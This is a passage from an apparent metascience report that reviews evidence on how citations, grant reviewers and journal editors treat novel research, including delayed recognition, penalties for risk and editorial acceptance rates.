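The other results are given as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of their field by citations, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%. They also had 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth rather than the middle 80%, and 18% higher odds of landing in the top tenth. If a paper would otherwise have a 10% chance of each, its chances would rise to about 11.1% for the bottom tenth and 11.4% for the top tenth.

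Wang and colleagues describe novel research as "high risk/high gain", but these differences are fairly small. The figure for the bottom tenth is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 28%. Moderately novel papers had slightly lower odds of landing in the bottom tenth than papers with no new combination, so a little novelty does not seem risky, at least for published work.

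Among papers with the same number of citations, the highly novel ones also had 26% higher odds of being cited by a later paper that reached the top 1% by citations.

### A slow start

The advantage takes time to appear. The table shows how much higher or lower novel papers' odds of being in the top 1% were than those of non-novel papers, by the number of years of citations counted. The year of publication counts as the first year.

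| Years counted | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3% (not significant) | −10% |
| 4 | +15% | −7% |
| 5 | +17% | −4% (not significant) |
| 9 | +40% | +7% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

Highly novel papers are behind in citation counts covering less than three years and ahead from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers need nine years to gain a significant lead. By comparison, well-cited papers usually receive most of their citations within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016).

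To see where the delay comes from, Wang and colleagues counted citations from the same field and from other fields separately. For the first seven years, highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel papers to be among the 1% most cited within their own field. After that they were about as likely, but never more likely. Moderately novel papers still had about 10% lower odds after 15 years.

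The long-run citation advantage of novel papers comes entirely from other fields. After 15 years, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% of their home field by citations from other fields, and moderately novel papers had 37% higher odds. Only highly novel papers had an advantage on a stricter test, which was whether a paper ranked among the most cited in some other subfield when compared with that subfield's own papers.

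Citations from other fields arrive slowly for all papers. On average, a paper receives fewer citations from other fields than from its own in each of the first seven years, and more afterwards. Novel papers rely more on citations from other fields, so they would start slowly even if nobody resisted them.

The delay in a paper's own field needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that established schools of thought resist novel approaches, but also that researchers may need more time to build on them. For instance, a laboratory that wanted to use Denk and Horstmann's method presumably had to get the equipment and learn to use it. Citation counts can't distinguish between these two explanations. Novel papers in journals with high impact factors also started slowly, so obscure journals can't fully explain the delay.

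These results come from a single year's papers, and several did not hold in the social sciences and humanities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the database's poor coverage of those fields, which is plausible but leaves open whether the results apply there. The results also depend on the new-pair score, which had no clear support from experts, so it matters whether other measures of novelty give similar results.

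### Novelty on a conventional base

Uzzi and colleagues used their measure of atypical combinations to predict which papers become hits, meaning the top 5% by citations over eight years. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000.

| | Low novelty | High novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Low conventionality | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| High conventionality | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Papers with mostly common combinations and a few very unusual ones became hits most often, at nearly twice the average rate. The pattern held in other decades and across most of science. High novelty adds about 3.3 hits per 100 papers whether conventionality is low or high, so the table doesn't show that novelty works only on a conventional base. High conventionality adds about 3.8 at either level of novelty.

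Conventionality may help because it makes a new idea easier to absorb. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry instead of his own calculus, and that Darwin began the *Origin of Species* with the familiar breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. Another explanation is that a paper built on common combinations usually belongs to a busy area of research, where many people are writing papers that could cite it. Uzzi and colleagues also note that such papers may benefit from being in the mainstream.

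The results of Uzzi and colleagues fit reasonably well with those of Wang and colleagues. In both studies, novel papers are more likely to be very highly cited, and an eight-year window is long enough for highly novel papers to overcome their slow start. However, most of the papers that Uzzi and colleagues call novel contain no first-ever pair of journals in their references, so we can learn little from their citations about how readers treat the most unusual work.

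### Sleeping beauties

Some papers take far longer than four years to attract attention. Scientists under evaluation sometimes insist that their neglected work is ahead of its time. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, calls this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose discoveries in plant genetics went unrecognized for thirty-four years. To see how often such claims turn out to be right, van Raan searched a database of about 20 million articles for "sleeping beauties", papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention.

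Van Raan found that sleeping beauties, papers that get few citations for years and then many, are rare. Of about a million articles from 1988, only 41 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received 21 to 30 in the next four. Another seven were cited as little in the first ten years but received more than 30 in the next four. In the formula he fitted to the data, the number of sleeping beauties falls with the 6.6th power of the citations they receive after the quiet period, so doubling the required number of citations leaves only about one paper in a hundred.

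The most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. For ten years nobody cited it, except perhaps Romans himself, and then it received 64 citations in four years. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Without that coincidence, the paper might have remained uncited for longer, or permanently.

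Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that the count depends on arbitrary cut-offs for the length of sleep and the number of citations. Their alternative, the beauty coefficient B, needs neither. One draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and measures how far the real count falls below the line in each year up to the peak:

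B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 citations in successive years. The line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so B = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper that follows the line exactly has B = 0, and one that receives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 8 has B = 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

Ke and colleagues found that B varied smoothly across 22 million papers, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Van Raan had also found a continuous distribution, with 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year, so the two studies disagree less about the facts than about which papers to count as sleeping beauties.

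Here too, late recognition tends to come from other disciplines. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Citations rose sharply in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, and in 1994 for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics.

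However, Ke and colleagues did not measure novelty, and many of their sleeping beauties seem to have been overlooked more because nobody had a use for them yet than because people resisted their ideas. Zachary's 1977 description of a social network, for example, met no resistance but went essentially unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted it as a standard test for methods of finding communities.

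Some late awakenings may be luck. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, a few neglected papers will become highly cited by chance. Ke and colleagues tested two simple random models on physics papers. One reshuffled the citations among papers, and the other tended to give each new citation to papers that already had many. Both produced far fewer extreme cases than the real data. The highest B after reshuffling was 30, while one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. This rules out the simplest kinds of luck, though a random model in which some papers are more appealing than others might do better.

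These studies cover papers that were eventually recognized, so they give limited reason to expect that a neglected paper will be. Van Raan found that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the less likely it is to become well cited later.

### The kind of novelty matters

Recent studies suggest that the reward for novelty depends on what is new about a paper and how researchers measure it. Xiang and colleagues come closest to repeating Wang and colleagues' work, using 22 million biomedical papers published between 1980 and 2020. With novelty measured by the route through a paper's topics, more novel papers had more dispersed citations and were more likely to reach the top 1%, for all five ways of calculating the distance between two topics. When they instead used the average or the 90th percentile of the same distances, some of the associations with top-1% status turned negative.

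Ai and colleagues studied about 41,000 papers on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations, separating new topics from new links between topics. Papers that linked distant topics received more citations over five years. So did papers that strengthened weak links, although the benefit faded once a link was well established. Papers that introduced a new topic did not receive significantly more citations.

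The missing gain could be another case of delay. Moderately novel papers in Wang and colleagues' study also had no advantage after five years, but they did after nine. Ai and colleagues also appear to use the Web of Science's broad subject categories as topics. If so, a paper that opened a new question within an existing category would not count as introducing a new topic, and the result may not apply to new topics in the everyday sense. Their finding on weak links is more relevant to this report, because it suggests that early follow-up work can be rewarded.

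Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, used a language model to sort the novelty claims in the introductions of 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles into theory, methods and results. Articles that claimed novelty only in results received about 19% more citations over five years than articles that claimed it in all three, and had 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1%.

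Zhao and colleagues left out the 74 articles that made no claim of novelty, so their comparison can't show whether novel papers are cited more in general. The classification is also a little suspicious. The model put 61% of the articles in the results-only group and 37% in the group claiming new theory, methods and results, but found only 41 articles that claimed new methods and results without new theory, which is surprisingly few for a large science journal. The model may have tended to assign all three labels whenever an introduction mentioned a method, in which case the group with all three would be a mixture of quite different papers.

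In *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, Wu (2025) measured a paper's originality separately from the activity around it. Wu used a language model to place the full texts of 105,082 economics papers on a map where papers with similar content lie close together. Wu calls a paper's distance from earlier work its spatial novelty. Temporal novelty is how quickly the paper's neighbourhood was changing in the years before it appeared, for example because more papers with similar content were being published. The table divides the papers at the median of each score.

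| Distance from earlier work | Change in the neighbourhood | Top quarter by citations | Disruptive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | 18.1% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| High | Slow | 19.7% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| Low | Fast | 29.1% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| High | Fast | 32.5% | 20.2% | 5.5% |

Being in a fast-moving area raised a paper's chance of high citations by 11 to 13 percentage points. Distance from earlier work added only 1.6 to 3.4 points, though it nearly doubled the chance of a positive disruption score. Wu argues that distance and timing amplify each other, because papers with both traits are the most likely to be both highly cited and disruptive. But that group's rates for the two outcomes are 32.5% and 20.2%, so if the outcomes were unrelated, 6.6% of its papers would achieve both. The actual share is lower, so it needs no special explanation.

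A routine paper on a fashionable subject can score highly on temporal novelty, which makes the name odd. On this evidence, economists who want citations gain much more from joining a busy area than from departing from earlier work. Part of the reason may again be the number of potential readers, since a growing area has more authors who might cite a given paper.

### Is the delay a bias?

Wang and colleagues use the word "bias" in their title, and they mainly criticize the use of short-term citation counts to evaluate research. "Bias" is a fair word for the problem with those counts, because an evaluator who counts citations over two years will systematically underrate highly novel papers compared with one who counts them over fifteen.

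That comparison relies on the fifteen-year count being the better guide to a paper's value, which is reasonable but not certain. Authors can cite a paper without agreeing with it, and a cited paper can be wrong. Work that prevents wasted effort, such as a failed replication that leads others to abandon a false claim, may receive few citations precisely because it succeeded. Citation counts are therefore a particularly poor way to compare the value of novelty with the value of checking and correcting earlier work.

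The word "bias" is harder to justify if it means that scientists are prejudiced against novel papers. Showing prejudice would require comparing novel and ordinary papers of equal quality, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proper measure of quality at the time of publication. They argue instead that quality cannot explain the whole pattern, because a difference in quality alone would not make novel papers start with fewer citations than other papers and later overtake them.

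The argument counts against both of these simple explanations, but a paper's quality can vary between readers and over time. A first attempt at a new method may be too unreliable for most specialists to use, then become valuable once others have improved it. It may also be more useful to people in another field than to the author's own colleagues. In either case, novel papers would be cited little at first and often later, even if no one had treated them unfairly, so "delay" is the safer word for the pattern in the citation data.

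A delay in citations can still discourage novel work, even if every reader is fair. A researcher whose contract is up for renewal two years after a paper appears has to rely on citations from the period when highly novel papers do worst.

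## Do grant reviewers penalise novel proposals?

Grant panels decide which research to pay for before anyone has done it. Metascientists call this ex ante review, and they call the judgement of finished work by journals and readers ex post review. A panel can judge a proposal only by its plan, the applicant's record and the panel's own expectations. If reviewers dislike novel plans, many novel papers will never be written, and citation studies cannot detect the loss.

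Many scientists are sure that reviewers penalise novel proposals, but this is hard to test. Funders rarely let outsiders see rejected proposals or individual scores, and a novel proposal may have been rejected for poor quality rather than for its novelty.

### An experiment inside a grant competition

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided some of these problems by helping to run a real competition. A US medical school offered seed money for research on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones. In the first phase, it asked individual researchers for ideas and hypotheses and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The best twelve each won $2,500 and a better chance at the $1 million in grants that followed.

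The evaluators were 142 accomplished researchers from the same school. Some had published on endocrine disease, some had only co-written papers with people who had, and the rest had no connection with it. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The process was triple blind, so evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were, and applicants did not know who was judging them. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

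Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's expertise. A professional librarian gave every proposal the subject headings that PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, uses for articles. The researchers compared these with the headings on the evaluator's own papers, again using a cosine, and ranked the pairs of proposals and evaluators from closest to most distant.

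Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal was about 1.1 points, or 0.86 points after adjusting for each evaluator's general strictness. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so this closeness caused the lower scores.

Novelty was the share of a proposal's pairs of headings that no earlier paper in PubMed had combined. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals but fell at the upper end, and the most novel fifth scored badly enough to make the overall relationship negative. So these evaluators marked down the least novel proposals as well as the most novel.

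The result for novelty is a correlation, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. The most novel proposals may also have been vaguer or less feasible, so the researchers adjusted for each proposal's subject, length, references and figures, and for its author's publications and citations. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, all involving proposals by authors from the host university.

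They argue that these adjustments miss little, because they explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal would. But with about 14 evaluators per proposal, the 689 evaluator-proposal pairs cover only about 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth is only about ten. With so few proposals, a long list of adjustments can reproduce most of the differences in their scores whether or not it captures their quality. The finding about distance therefore deserves much more confidence than the better-known finding about novelty.

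### Self-interest or limited judgement?

Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that rivalry explains why experts score harshly, although a good proposal in a reviewer's own specialty may compete with the reviewer for money and attention. Rivalry should be strongest over highly novel proposals close to the evaluator's specialty, but evaluators' treatment of novelty did not depend on how close a proposal was. Scores also fell steadily as proposals came closer, with no sudden drop for the very closest. Nearly all evaluators followed this pattern, and it did not differ detectably between senior and junior ones.

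Distant evaluators gave higher scores on average, and their scores were no more scattered. Ignorance alone does not explain this either, because guessing would have scattered the scores more without raising the average.

Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to the limits of expert judgement. Specialists notice flaws that outsiders miss, while a proposal's merits are easier for everyone to see. Even specialists have to judge a highly novel proposal by what they know about more familiar work, and they may misread it.

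The explanation for distance is convincing. The one for novelty rests mainly on ruling out alternatives, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out an important one, that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average. They ask why, in that case, evaluators did not disagree more about novel proposals, whose results should vary more widely. But uncertain results need not produce disagreement, since reviewers can all agree that a project has a one in ten chance of working.

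### How reviewers respond to other reviewers

The evaluators in this experiment worked alone, but most grant panels exchange opinions. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of this exchange in two more medical competitions, with 369 evaluators, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. Each evaluator first scored a proposal alone. Most then saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own. The experimenters had invented those scores, which therefore did not reflect any real reviewer's opinion of the proposal.

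Evaluators who saw lower scores than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

Part of the gap between downward and upward changes comes from the study's design. An evaluator who starts near the top of the scale can only be shown lower scores, and has plenty of room to lower their own. When Lane and colleagues kept only the middling scores, where evaluators could be shown either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 points up, a difference well within the margin of error. But when they compared the same evaluator's responses to different sets of scores, the gap widened again, to 0.91 points down and 0.51 up. Criticism probably carries more weight than praise, but how much more is uncertain.

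In the second competition, the evaluators also explained their decisions. After they saw lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the proposal itself, often its weaknesses, compared with 62% after they saw similar scores. More evaluators who saw similar scores simply wrote that they were confident in their judgement.

In the 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match those the other reviewers had actually given, evaluators lowered a quarter of their scores and raised only 9%. Four of the ten leading proposals in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost their places. However, these rankings rest on only about two reviews per proposal, so even a small revision could move a proposal a long way.

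Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing opinions leads reviewers to favour proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths and obvious faults. This could well hurt novel proposals, but that is an inference, because the experiments measured neither novelty nor risk.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research, ranks proposals mainly by their average score. A proposal that every reviewer finds fairly good can therefore beat one that half the reviewers love and half reject. Scientists may not want panels to work this way. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to imagine making the decisions themselves. Participants repeatedly ranked four projects, each with a real title and abstract but 30 invented reviewer scores.

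The average score mattered most to them by far, but between projects with the same average, they tended to prefer the one whose reviewers disagreed more. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. If reviewers split evenly between scores of 4 and 8, where 9 is the best, the average is 6 and the variance is 4, so these researchers would value the project about as much as one that every reviewer had given 6.4. When budgets are tight, following their preferences would reverse about 5% of funding decisions.

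Researchers' preference for projects on which reviewers disagreed was stronger when the project was close to their own field. Specialists may therefore score proposals harshly themselves but still be willing to back one that divides other reviewers.

Carson and colleagues also found that low scores hurt a project about as much as high scores helped it. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Lane and colleagues, because Carson's participants saw all the scores at once and had not already committed to one. The choices were hypothetical, though, and only 9.2% of the scientists contacted for this study and a companion experiment finished. Scientists who thought the NIH was too cautious may have been more likely to take part. In the companion experiment, participants chose a portfolio of projects and then lost part of their budget. They tended to drop the projects that reviewers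 disagreed about more.

It is also unclear whether favouring proposals that divide reviewers would help novel work. Carson and colleagues expect novel ideas to divide reviewers, but the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If that is typical, rewarding disagreement would favour many proposals that are not novel.

### Funders that ask for breakthroughs

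Reviewers might treat novelty better if the funder told them to look for it. Sinergia, a programme of the Swiss National Science Foundation, funds collaborative breakthrough research. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) examined the 255 applications it received from 2008 to 2012. They measured the novelty of the applicants, not the proposals. A scientist counted as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had never been cited together before, and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair.

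Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. They were also 31 percentage points less likely to win, after adjustment for the team's publications, citations, earlier grants and other characteristics. Teams with a small share of novel scientists did no worse than teams with none.

These figures rest on few cases. Only about 35 applications had a novel leader, and about ten of them won, a success rate of 29% against 47% for the rest. That is a gap of 18 points before adjustment. The gap would have almost disappeared if five more of the 35 had won in place of other applicants.

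Ayoubi and colleagues also found that scientists whose work was more novel were about 15% more likely than comparable scientists to apply for a grant, so any bias among the reviewers had not deterred them.

The European Research Council (ERC) provides a larger test. The European Union set it up in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain", and the ERC told its panels not to shy away from risk. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed about 8,700 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They measured novelty with the new-pair score they had devised earlier. They classed an applicant's record as highly novel if at least one of the applicant's papers from the previous five years was in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

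Before adjustment, applicants with highly novel records succeeded about as often as others. But they were also more likely to have written a highly cited paper, which greatly improved an applicant's chances. After adjusting for citations, number of publications and other differences, Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty for highly novel records. In their model, such a record would lower an otherwise 10% chance of funding to about 7%. A highly cited paper more than offset this penalty, but among applicants who had one, those without a highly novel record still did better.

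Veugelers and colleagues still found a penalty, though a smaller one, when they used a version of Uzzi's atypicality score, which should somewhat reassure readers who distrust the new-pair score. The penalty was also smaller when they counted the top 5% of papers as novel instead of the top 1%, which fits the experimental finding that reviewers object mainly to extreme novelty. Early-career applicants faced a larger penalty than established ones, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

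They suggest that panel members may have relied on quick signals, such as recent citations and journal prestige, because each panel had to screen 100 to 200 applications in the first round. Those signals work against novel papers. They also suggest that outside experts are especially hard on novelty in their own specialty, and cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in support. In that experiment, however, close experts gave lower scores in general but did not penalise novelty more than distant evaluators did.

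Rejection may also have made applicants' later work less novel. Early-career researchers who were rejected in the final round became less likely to publish highly novel work over the following five years, though the fall is only marginally significant. The winners became slightly more likely to publish such work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants learned that novelty is not rewarded, but the rejected applicants may also have had less money for ambitious work.

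Neither the Swiss nor the European study could examine the proposals. A scientist who once wrote a highly novel paper may have applied with a conventional project, and reviewers may have objected to something other than novelty. The European study also uses novelty as a proxy for risk. The title of its published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), replaces the working paper's "risky" with "novel", which describes the measurement better.

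### Penalising risk while rewarding novelty

The change of wording matters because reviewers may treat risk and novelty in opposite ways. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea was novel but simple to test.

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied how reviewers treat each quality in renewals of the R01, the NIH grant on which most established biomedical laboratories depend. When an R01 runs out, its holder can compete for another cycle of funding. Of the 103,164 grant cycles in the study, which ran from 1980 to 2015, 45% led to a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to the proposals, so they estimated risk in four ways from the papers each grant had produced.

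For each measure, the table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth. The comparisons adjust for factors including the investigator's age, record and previous funding, the institution's NIH funding, the review panel and the year.

| Measure of risk | What it measures | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
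| Disruption | Disruption index of the grant's most disruptive paper | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Share of topic pairs new to the investigator | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Share of topic pairs that no other funded researcher under the same panel had proposed that year | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that riskier grants did worse on every measure, while novel grants did better. They defined novelty as the share of a grant's topic pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. The advantage for novel grants was about as large as the penalty for risky ones, and accounting for novelty barely changed the penalty. The same review system can therefore penalise risk and favour novelty, so evidence of a penalty on one is not evidence of a penalty on the other.

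This appears to contradict the experiment at the medical school, but the two studies measured different degrees of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs of topics that nobody had ever combined. Azoulay and Greenblatt's three-year limit also counts work in a young and growing area as novel, like the temporal novelty that Wu found to be well cited in economics. The difference in measures cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Azoulay and Greenblatt obtained similar results with a one-year limit and with a count of new phrases in titles and abstracts.

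The timing of the review probably matters as well. The evaluators at the medical school saw only an idea, whereas reviewers of a renewal can also see what the first cycle produced. A novel idea that has already led to good papers is no longer very risky to fund. Every grant in the sample had also won funding at least once, so if reviewers had turned down the most novel proposals at the start, the data would not include them.

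Part of the penalty on the first measure of risk may be a reward for consistently good work. A grant whose papers are all highly cited counts as low risk on that measure, because the gap between its best and worst papers is small.

For disruption, most of the difference in renewal rates comes from the least disruptive grants. The least disruptive tenth had a renewal rate 8.9 points above the middle of the range, while the most disruptive tenth was only 2.2 points below it. The most disruptive grants of all were even renewed more often than slightly less disruptive ones. Reviewers seem to reward building on earlier research more than they penalise overturning it.

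The penalty for pivoting may partly reflect investigators' own choices, because a grant also counts as not renewed if its holder never applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most holders do apply, because the renewal rate in their sample is close to the NIH's published success rate for renewal applications. But investigators who have moved to a new subject have more reason than most to apply for a new grant instead.

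Other gaps in the data could hide part of the penalty. The study omits grants that produced no papers, which probably include many risky projects that failed. Scientists who expect reviewers to be cautious may also never propose their riskiest projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as robust correlations and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

### Proposals that call themselves novel

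Applicants behave as though novelty helps them win funding. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined funded and unfunded applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. Proposals with a higher percentage of promotional words, such as "novel", were more likely to be funded. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), a related analysis of more than 11,000 biomedical applications, found that promotional language could be associated with more than 50% higher odds of funding, even after adjustment for the applicant's earlier publications and grants. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 27%.

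Promotional language may not itself persuade reviewers. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more of it also scored higher on estimated innovativeness and predicted citations, so applicants may use stronger words when they have better ideas. Experienced applicants may also have learned both to write good proposals and to advertise them. Peng and colleagues' computer experiments suggest that promotional words can make a proposal seem more positive, but the experiments do not show that these words change a panel's decision.

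Still, applicants can call any proposal "novel". Reviewers could easily like the claim of novelty but mark down the proposals that depart furthest from earlier work. If so, applicants would do best to propose a fairly safe project and describe it as novel.

### How much caution is reasonable?

Some penalty for risk may be appropriate. Public funders have to account for their spending, and a long list of failures is hard to defend. Scientists also tend to be optimistic about their own projects, so someone else has to be sceptical.

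Risk alone is a weak reason for a large funder to reject a project. An agency with thousands of grants can accept many failures if its successes are valuable enough, so it should care mainly about the average return. A better reason for caution is that risky proposals may have a lower average return. The higher citation counts of novel papers do not refute this, because citation data leave out projects that never produced a paper.

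Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that the NIH's penalty is too large. One is that the penalty tends to be heavier for new investigators and, on two of the four measures, for more novel research. They argue that reviewers know least about the value of such work, so a funder would learn most by funding it. That is a sensible principle for choosing what to explore, but an uneven record may also be more worrying in a beginner than in a scientist with decades of success.

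The other reason is that, among renewed grants, patents cited the papers from riskier ones more often, although for extreme outcomes this reversed when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for productivity in the first cycle. They argue that if risky grants that win renewal do better than safe ones, reviewers must have held them to a higher standard.

That does not follow if risky proposals also vary more in merit. Suppose reviewers can measure merit perfectly and renew every proposal that scores at least 60. Safe proposals are spread evenly between 50 and 70, and risky ones between 20 and 90. Half of the safe proposals pass, and those that pass average 65. Only 43% of the risky proposals pass, but those that pass average 75. The risky proposals are renewed less often, and the renewed ones have better results, even though reviewers held both groups to the same standard and the risky group had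 lower average merit.

A funder would learn more by looking at the proposals closest to the funding cutoff. If the risky proposals that barely won funding do better than the safe ones that barely won it, the standard for risky work is too high. Better still, the funder could fund a random sample of the risky proposals its reviewers rejected and follow them long enough to see which ones succeeded.

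## Do journals prefer new findings to extensions and replications?

Unlike grant panels, journal editors and reviewers can read the finished paper. But their preferences are hard to study because few publishers reveal which manuscripts they rejected. Researchers cannot tell from published papers alone whether editors welcome novel work or accept only the very best of it.

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses confidential review records from two publishers. The records cover 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals in 2018. Both sets include manuscripts the editors rejected.

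### Which manuscripts do editors accept?

Teplitskiy and colleagues used Uzzi's measure to score the manuscripts for novelty and conventionality. A paper's novelty score depends on its rarest pairs of cited journals, and its conventionality score depends on its typical pairs. They divided the manuscripts into fifths on each score and compared acceptance rates, adjusting for the journal, the numbers of authors and references, and other differences.

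Editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. That is a sizeable advantage when the average acceptance rate is 32%, but the most conventional fifth had a much larger advantage over the least conventional, at 19.9 points. *Cell* was the exception, and its editors accepted conventional manuscripts less often. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that editors of a leading journal may want to set it apart from competitors, or may have more time and expertise to judge unusual work, but did not test either explanation.

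They also conclude, by adding the two estimates together, that manuscripts with both qualities generally did best. The two scores are highly correlated, and the sample was too small to test reliably whether having both qualities has any effect beyond the sum of the two estimates.

The 5.9-point advantage for novelty compares manuscripts that cite an equally wide range of journals. Novel manuscripts usually cite a wider range (the correlation is 0.50), and each standard deviation of extra breadth lowered the acceptance rate by 4.6 points. At that correlation, the most novel fifth would average about 1.4 standard deviations more breadth than the least novel fifth, which would lower its acceptance rate by about 6 points and cancel the advantage. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that editors like unusual combinations mainly in papers that are otherwise focused.

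A bigger worry is that Teplitskiy and colleagues had to leave out rejected manuscripts that they could not trace to a later publication, because they calculated the scores mostly from published reference lists. The untraced manuscripts made up 46.1% of the rejected manuscripts at *Cell*.

Much of the 5.9-point difference could be an artefact if rejected novel manuscripts are harder to publish elsewhere. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional manuscripts and accepts 20 of each, and 35 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 45 of the rejected conventional ones later appear elsewhere. In a sample of only published manuscripts, the journal's acceptance rate would be 36% for novel manuscripts (20 of 55) and 31% for conventional ones (20 of 65), although the editors had no preference.

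Teplitskiy and colleagues checked a subset of *Cell* manuscripts for which they had the original files and found that novelty at submission predicted acceptance there too. This removes the worry that the result came from authors changing their references during revision. But the subset appears to contain only manuscripts that eventually reached print, so it has the same gap.

### Editors or reviewers?

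Editors first decide whether to send a manuscript to outside reviewers and then, once the reviews are in, whether to accept it. At the first stage, editors sent out the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the difference was 14.5 points. They also sent out the most conventional fifth 14.6 points more often than the least conventional fifth, but *Cell* editors sent out the most conventional fifth 10.2 points less often.

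Reviewers showed no strong preference on novelty or conventionality, except at the physics journals. Reviewers at those journals were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to give a positive recommendation to the most novel fifth of manuscripts than to the least novel fifth, and the gap for conventionality was similar. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, which the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues also found.

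At the last stage, Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts with equally positive recommendations. Editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 7.0 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points. Rejections missing from the data would have to be very unevenly spread across novelty levels to produce a gap that large, so the *Cell* result is the best evidence that some editors favour novelty.

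It is less clear how far editors depart from their reviewers. The study scores a recommendation as 0 if the reviewer advised rejection and 1 for anything from major revisions to immediate acceptance. A manuscript that both reviewers would accept immediately can get the same score as one that both say needs major revisions. If reviewers were more enthusiastic about novel manuscripts in ways this score misses, an editor who simply followed the reviews would appear to favor novelty independently.

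### Lower impact factors and longer waits

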